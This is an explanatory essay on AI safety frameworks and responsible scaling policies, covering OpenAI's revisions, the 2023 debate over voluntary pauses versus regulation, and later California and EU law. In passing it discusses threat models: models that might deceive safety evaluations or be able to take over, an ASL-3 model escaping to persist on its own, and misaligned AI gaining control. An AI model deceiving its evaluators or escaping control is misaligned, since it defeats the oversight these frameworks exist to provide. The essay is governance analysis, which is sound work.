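Mowshowitz thought the framework was better than he had expected. He liked the frequent testing, the separate limits for deployment and further training, and the rule that the worst category determines the overall risk. But much of it was unfinished. OpenAI presented its tests only as illustrations. One would compare biologists using a search engine with biologists who also had GPT, but OpenAI had written "X%" in place of the results. The scorecard was a template with invented ratings, so outsiders could not tell how OpenAI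 rated GPT-4. OpenAI called its risk levels "speculative".

A more serious problem was that the threshold for "critical" was too high. Under one of the two definitions for cyberattacks, a model had to be able to exploit "all software projects" to qualify. A model that could break into most of the world's software might therefore rate only "high", and OpenAI could continue developing it. Mowshowitz proposed replacing "all" with "a majority of" or even "a substantial percentage of".

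He also objected that a company that stops at "critical" has already built a critical model, which he thought was dangerous even to keep. He wanted OpenAI to stop when further training could plausibly produce one. OpenAI had partly allowed for this by applying its rules to models it forecast would become critical, but this protection depended on the accuracy of its forecasts.

### What OpenAI changed in 2025

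OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the beta on 15 April 2025, keeps the "high" and "critical" levels but drops "low" and "medium", which the company said had played no part in its decisions. It also drops the post-mitigation rating. OpenAI can now release a model with "high" capability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The advisory group assesses the safeguards from a written report, and the leadership makes the final decision. The new test suits safeguards such as monitoring, which can reduce risk without making the model less capable, but it depends on judgement rather than a fixed threshold.

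OpenAI also changed the categories it tracks, which are now biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons, and autonomous replication and adaptation, to a list of subjects for further research. It removed persuasion, the category in its own worked example, arguing that the harms did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive" and cited the old "critical" level.

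OpenAI lowered the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks from "all software projects" to many well-defended critical systems, much as Mowshowitz had suggested. But a model that could help anyone make a known biological weapon no longer counted as critical. OpenAI promised to halt further development of any critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

A new clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and must also publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The requirement to remain more protective sets a low minimum, because the clause applies only when the rival's safeguards are already weaker than OpenAI's.

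OpenAI does not seem to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. This document covers harmful manipulation, which was part of the persuasion category that OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

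### The first "critical" model

In 2023 OpenAI also described a hypothetical model that it expected to reach "critical" risk for cyberattacks. In the example, OpenAI stopped training the model until safeguards could bring the risk down to "high". A similar case arose in August 2026 with Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capability. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and monitored the model's actions during training and testing.

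On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was critical. OpenAI released the model within days. According to the Japanese news site ITmedia NEWS (2026), the company limited the model's cybersecurity uses to defence and planned to open its more advanced functions in stages.

A test result had therefore led to a partial pause and tighter security, as intended under the framework. But the 2025 version called for a halt to further development, and in August OpenAI stopped only some of the work. Strictly speaking, it had not yet found that Astra was critical. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, yet in September it still linked to the April 2025 announcement. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could have released Astra only if safeguards had reduced its rating from "critical" to "medium". Without post-mitigation ratings, outsiders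 cannot tell whether the safeguards would have done so.

### The spread of frameworks

At a second AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a third summit in Paris the following February. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise was voluntary but went well beyond what most companies had offered in October 2023. Google DeepMind had published its framework days before the Seoul summit, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025.

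METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers and gave them a median score of about 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score only 54 per cent. Many commitments were too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or to check afterwards whether it had done what it promised.

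The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. The institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, is not neutral, but its finding fits both Anthropic's current policy and OpenAI's clause about careless rivals.

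## The argument over regulation and pauses

In October and November 2023, people who feared an AI catastrophe argued over whether to support responsible scaling policies. They disagreed about whether a company's promise to stop later would help or hinder efforts to get governments to impose a stop. Most of the debate took place on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, and the EA Forum, a similar site for the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

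Several participants had a stake in the outcome. Evan Hubinger disclosed at the start of *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy, though he had earlier spent three years at MIRI. Karnofsky disclosed a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his marriage. Among the critics, Campos had spent ten months helping to write AI standards, which he wanted developers to use instead of RSPs.

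### When a pause should start

Hubinger argued that anyone who calls for a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should therefore ask companies and governments to write that condition into RSPs. He thought a general call for a pause gave governments nothing definite to enact, and that an RSP would also be easier to accept, because its strictest terms would apply only to future models and companies give up possible future profits more readily than present ones.

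Hubinger's plan depended on distinguishing capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could do something harmful if it tried, from safety evaluations, which measure whether it would try. He thought careful testers could make capability evaluations reliable, but nobody knew how to do safety evaluations reliably. Capability evaluations would be enough while models were too weak to seize control from people. For stronger models, the policies would leave an openly acknowledged gap until researchers understood a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception. Meanwhile, governments would turn the policies into law. A company whose model might be able to take over would then have to show that it understood the model, or stop scaling until it could.

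This argument is about how a pause ends, but people who wanted an immediate pause disagreed mainly about when it should start. Karnofsky had a clear condition for resuming, which was that developers should know how to go somewhat further with negligible catastrophic risk. He still wrote that, if it were up to him, the world would pause now, because even a modest increase in scale might produce a catastrophically dangerous model. An RSP with the same condition would let companies continue until a test gave a warning.

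Hubinger sympathised with people who wanted a permanent stop, but thought it unrealistic. He suggested that the best route to one was an RSP with thresholds that were essentially impossible to meet. In MIRI's review of the company policies, Soares wrote that no scaling of frontier AI was responsible at present. He wanted to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans indefinitely and put the effort into alternatives such as enhancing human intelligence. He considered requiring developers to show that they understood their models before scaling, much as Hubinger proposed, but would drop the idea if it interfered at all with a complete and lasting halt.

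Soares thought it was good for companies to start stating when they would pause. But he wanted them not to scale by default, and to do so only if specified signs showed that they really needed to. He also asked what governments would do if the leading companies' tests gave warnings and smaller groups were not far behind. An RSP cannot settle that question, because it binds only the company that adopts it.

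Christiano agreed that an immediate pause would be safest in an ideal world. He thought the current risk was low enough for companies to continue if they had good plans for detecting danger and responding to it. Very good, well-implemented RSPs might cut the risk tenfold, because he expected clear signs of dangerous capabilities before a catastrophe. A lasting, enforced global pause that also covered the production of computing hardware would cut the risk further.

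He was much less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone. Chip production would continue, so developers could catch up quickly once the pause ended, and AI development might move to countries with laxer rules. One reader replied that continuing to train ever larger models also adds to the stock of hardware, because it attracts investment in chips.

Christiano's tenfold figure was a judgement, not a calculation. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who agreed with most of his case, thought a fivefold figure was more plausible. Christiano accepted that people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it still imposed a 1 per cent risk of extinction.

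Karnofsky was more pessimistic about the risk. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, at between 10 and 90 per cent if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon and on the current course. He thought adequate protections could not be ready in time if such systems arrived within a few years. He backed RSPs because he did not expect the global pause he preferred, and he thought a partial one might make things worse. For example, hardware and methods might keep improving during a temporary ban on large training runs, leading to extremely fast progress when it ended. He would probably have welcomed an American law against training models larger than existing ones, even without international enforcement, but would have opposed a poorly enforced executive order that the next administration was likely to overturn.

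Karnofsky also hoped that RSPs' appeal to both sides would lead them to agree that some evidence would justify a pause, and then to debate which evidence. Campos objected that this was a compromise only with people less worried than Karnofsky. Karnofsky replied that this was what he had meant, and that compromising with people who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress.

### A prototype for law or a substitute for it

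Christiano thought RSPs would make regulation easier by giving governments working practices to copy and making strict precautions seem normal. He said he would have had significant reservations about RSPs if he had expected them to make regulation harder. Hubinger pointed out that voluntary commitments had often come before regulation. If 80 per cent of companies accept a safety standard and the rest go ahead without it, a government can see what to require of them.

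Amodei made a similar case to the governments at Bletchley. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, he called RSPs "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He hoped legislators would take the best parts of several companies' policies and add testing, auditing and oversight, rather than copy Anthropic's policy, which he considered a first attempt.

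Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, feared that RSPs would reassure policymakers instead. In a reply to Hubinger, he wrote that advocates described an ideal policy with specific tests and consequences, while Anthropic's actual policy left its plans for the most dangerous models until later. He thought politicians who confused the two might use a brief period of public concern to adopt a weak measure. Wasil also thought that groups like Anthropic and ARC Evals made a moratorium less likely by calling it unrealistic. He wanted them to tell governments that nobody knew how to scale safely and that the world might need to stop for decades.

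Hubinger replied that he welcomed stronger demands and did not think RSPs were the only policy worth pursuing, but that they were the most effective way to pause that he knew of. Another reader defended the gaps in Anthropic's policy, arguing that nobody could yet write much better commitments. Wasil saw that as a reason not to offer RSPs to governments as a model.

Karnofsky took seriously the danger that the companies' own policies would displace regulation, but thought it fairly small. If the public wanted strict rules, he argued, governments would treat those policies as a minimum. If it did not, getting the industry to accept conditional pauses would be a major gain.

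In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Gabe (2023) accused supporters of RSPs of dishonesty. Connor Leahy headed Conjecture, a smaller AI company, and campaigned for a halt. Leahy and Gabe said that many safety researchers privately wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop but supported RSPs much more vocally, so opponents of a halt could tell politicians that even the safety community did not want one. They called the researchers' behaviour lying because it predictably led people to believe something false.

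A commenter answered that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15. Another asked whether the silent researchers believed what Leahy and Gabe attributed to them. Christiano and Karnofsky published their views on a pause the same week. Both thought a global pause would be safest, as the accusation implied, but they had now said so openly.

A third commenter, who did not fully share the authors' view, explained why people distrusted the companies. Amazon had just promised Anthropic $4 billion, which gave Anthropic a strong incentive to conclude that its models had not yet reached ASL-3.

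ARC Evals responded to this kind of criticism on 26 October by revising its explanation of RSPs. The earlier version, preserved in *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, had called them "a pragmatic middle ground" between seeking a moratorium and thinking it too early to worry. The revised text drops that phrase and adds that voluntary commitments will not be enough to contain the risks and that RSPs are not a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". A footnote explains that readers had also feared ARC Evals would seem to prefer conditional pauses to an immediate one, even if the world could achieve an immediate pause globally and reliably.

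ARC Evals also weakened its claim that adopting an RSP should be a strong signal that a developer "will in fact identify when it's too dangerous". In the revision, it wrote only that adoption should "ideally" be a strong signal of how likely the developer is to do so. These changes addressed part of Wasil's complaint, but policymakers who had read the first version might not read the second.

ARC Evals kept the name "responsible scaling policies". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to it in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a published conversation with Greenblatt. He said the name implied that companies could scale responsibly and should normally keep scaling. He suggested "conditional pause commitments", under which companies would state when they would stop and when they would resume. Greenblatt preferred this name too, but pointed out that it left out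 the safeguards, which partly determine whether a company needs to stop. Greenblatt also valued written policies because employees could cite them when objecting to a decision or reporting a breach.

Habryka was more troubled by Anthropic's undefined ASL-4, which he called an "IOU" for the most crucial decisions. He worried that the policy might win Anthropic the support of safety researchers now and that the company might never define ASL-4. By then, so many researchers might depend on good relations with AI companies that few would be free to withdraw their support. Greenblatt gave about a 60 per cent chance that Anthropic would produce ASL-4 tests and some specific safeguards within two years, provided that no model triggered ASL-3 first. Habryka roughly agreed. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, the definitions of the ASL-4 safeguards were due, but most were still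 missing.

### The comparison with other dangerous industries

Campos thought developers had reinvented risk management badly. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), he compared ARC Evals' five components with ISO 31000, a general risk-management standard from the International Organization for Standardization. Under such standards, an organisation first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then looks for everything that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, and reduces the risks to an acceptable level. Afterwards it monitors them and reports to the people affected. Campos regarded capability tests as a useful form of monitoring, but thought RSPs used them in place of the earlier steps.

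Campos's main complaint was that RSPs set no numerical limits on risk. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to persist in the real world by itself. Campos asked whether this meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If such a model escaped, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky. American regulators, by contrast, require nuclear reactor designs to keep the estimated chance of core damage to one in 10,000 a year.

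The same gap affected capability thresholds. ARC Evals had given the example of a model that would make most people with a life sciences degree as effective at developing bioweapons as specialists with doctorates. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable for only a tenth of these graduates to gain that ability. He saw no way to decide without a limit on the probability and scale of the harm.

He also found no systematic search for dangers beyond the few the companies had already named. He pointed to Chernobyl, where the engineers had not thought the accident possible. An RSP might also miss dangers that arise when several capabilities combine. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ARC Evals responsible scaling policies* similarly objected that a commitment that depends on the risks a developer notices does nothing about those it misses. The commenter thought that, without fundamental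 advances, tests could show that a model was dangerous but not that it was safe.

Campos's third objection was to the exception a company could invoke if its rivals were reckless. He called it the "white knight clause" and said it "kills commitments", because every company can regard itself as the good one. Anthropic could say it needed to be at the frontier to make AI safe, and Meta could say that open models prevented a concentration of power. Campos doubted that having to notify the authorities would deter anyone, since the exception would apply only after governments had failed to control the rivals, and they might also fail to control the company invoking it. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted a weaker version of the clause.

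Campos's alternative also had weaknesses. He admitted that experts from other industries considered the ISO standards very weak. ISO 31000 lets each organisation choose its own limits, so a company could adopt the standard and still set lenient ones. Risk estimates for AI would also rest largely on opinion. When Campos informally polled forecasters and safety researchers he knew on ASL-3 systems, several put the annual chance of extinction above 1 per cent, and one estimate was as high as 5 per cent.

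He answered that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had too few accidents to calculate from, but improved their estimates with practice. He proposed that an independent panel estimate risks such as the yearly chance that China, Russia or North Korea would steal an ASL-3 model, and publish its methods. This would let outsiders see what level of risk a company was accepting, though it would not make the estimates accurate.

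Hubinger found the comparison frustrating. He agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient, but thought the real question was whether putting them into law now would make better laws easier to pass later, and that Campos had barely addressed it. Campos expected dangerous models to arrive before governments had time to revise a weak law, whereas Hubinger expected many chances to revise it because AI's growing economic importance would keep bringing AI back to politicians' attention.

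Campos asked for an example of any industry that had substantially raised its safety standards within five years. Karnofsky replied that companies often update their own policies faster than whole industries revise their standards. AI companies have since revised their policies often, as Karnofsky expected, but not always to make them stricter. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both added broader exceptions that apply when rivals are careless.

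### How the predictions turned out

ARC Evals had hoped more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong RSP within a few months, and OpenAI's framework arguably met that hope in December. In *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy and long term benefit*, a later LessWrong reviewer called Anthropic's policy a likely catalyst for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and for the Seoul commitments. But the reviewer thought Anthropic had misled the safety community in practice, because its policy did not strictly require a pause and the company was unlikely to wait for sufficient safeguards.

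A reviewer of Hubinger's post reached a similar conclusion in early 2025. The reviewer wrote that pauses enforced through international regulation might be "done right", but that voluntary RSPs were not. The reviewer saw no likely path to 80 per cent of companies having reasonable policies in time, and thought the political climate had become less favourable to lasting regulation. Hubinger replied that government action had been part of his plan from the start. The reviewer accepted this but thought the post's title implied more. By 2026 Hubinger considered the necessary regulation extremely unlikely and advised people to put less weight on his original case for RSPs.

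Greenblatt also became more cynical. He later wished he had said in 2023 that companies probably would not pause alone, and that voluntary policies could at best build agreement or encourage work on safeguards. He no longer expected companies to commit in advance to specific tests that they could not game. He suggested that they instead promise a review by outsiders, who would see internal evidence and publish a verdict on the level of risk.

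Karnofsky now says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he lists the aims as pushing companies to work urgently on safeguards, trying out practices that governments could adopt, and building agreement about the risks. This fits his 2023 writing, which presented consensus as a route to regulation. But he concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pause even if other companies did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

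### What the law now requires

Safety frameworks did become a legal requirement, though a weaker one than Hubinger had wanted. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required some AI developers to publish a framework, follow it and explain any significant change. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards and protects its model weights. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation.

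SB 53 does not require a pause or set the thresholds. A company that promises to pause could face a penalty for failing to do so, but it can also publish a weaker promise. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from such models. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write a framework, define in advance how much risk they will accept, and look systematically for risks, as Campos had wanted. They may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its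 risks acceptable. This amounts to a conditional pause, but the company sets the criteria and makes the first judgement. The European Commission can investigate and, under the Act, ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

Voluntary frameworks therefore did not prevent legislation, and both California and the EU built on them. But both sets of rules let companies choose their own limits, which is close to the weak starting point that Wasil feared. Nobody can show whether legislators would have gone further if the companies had offered no frameworks. As of December 2026, US federal law does not require AI developers to adopt a safety framework, or to pause if they cannot make a model safe.
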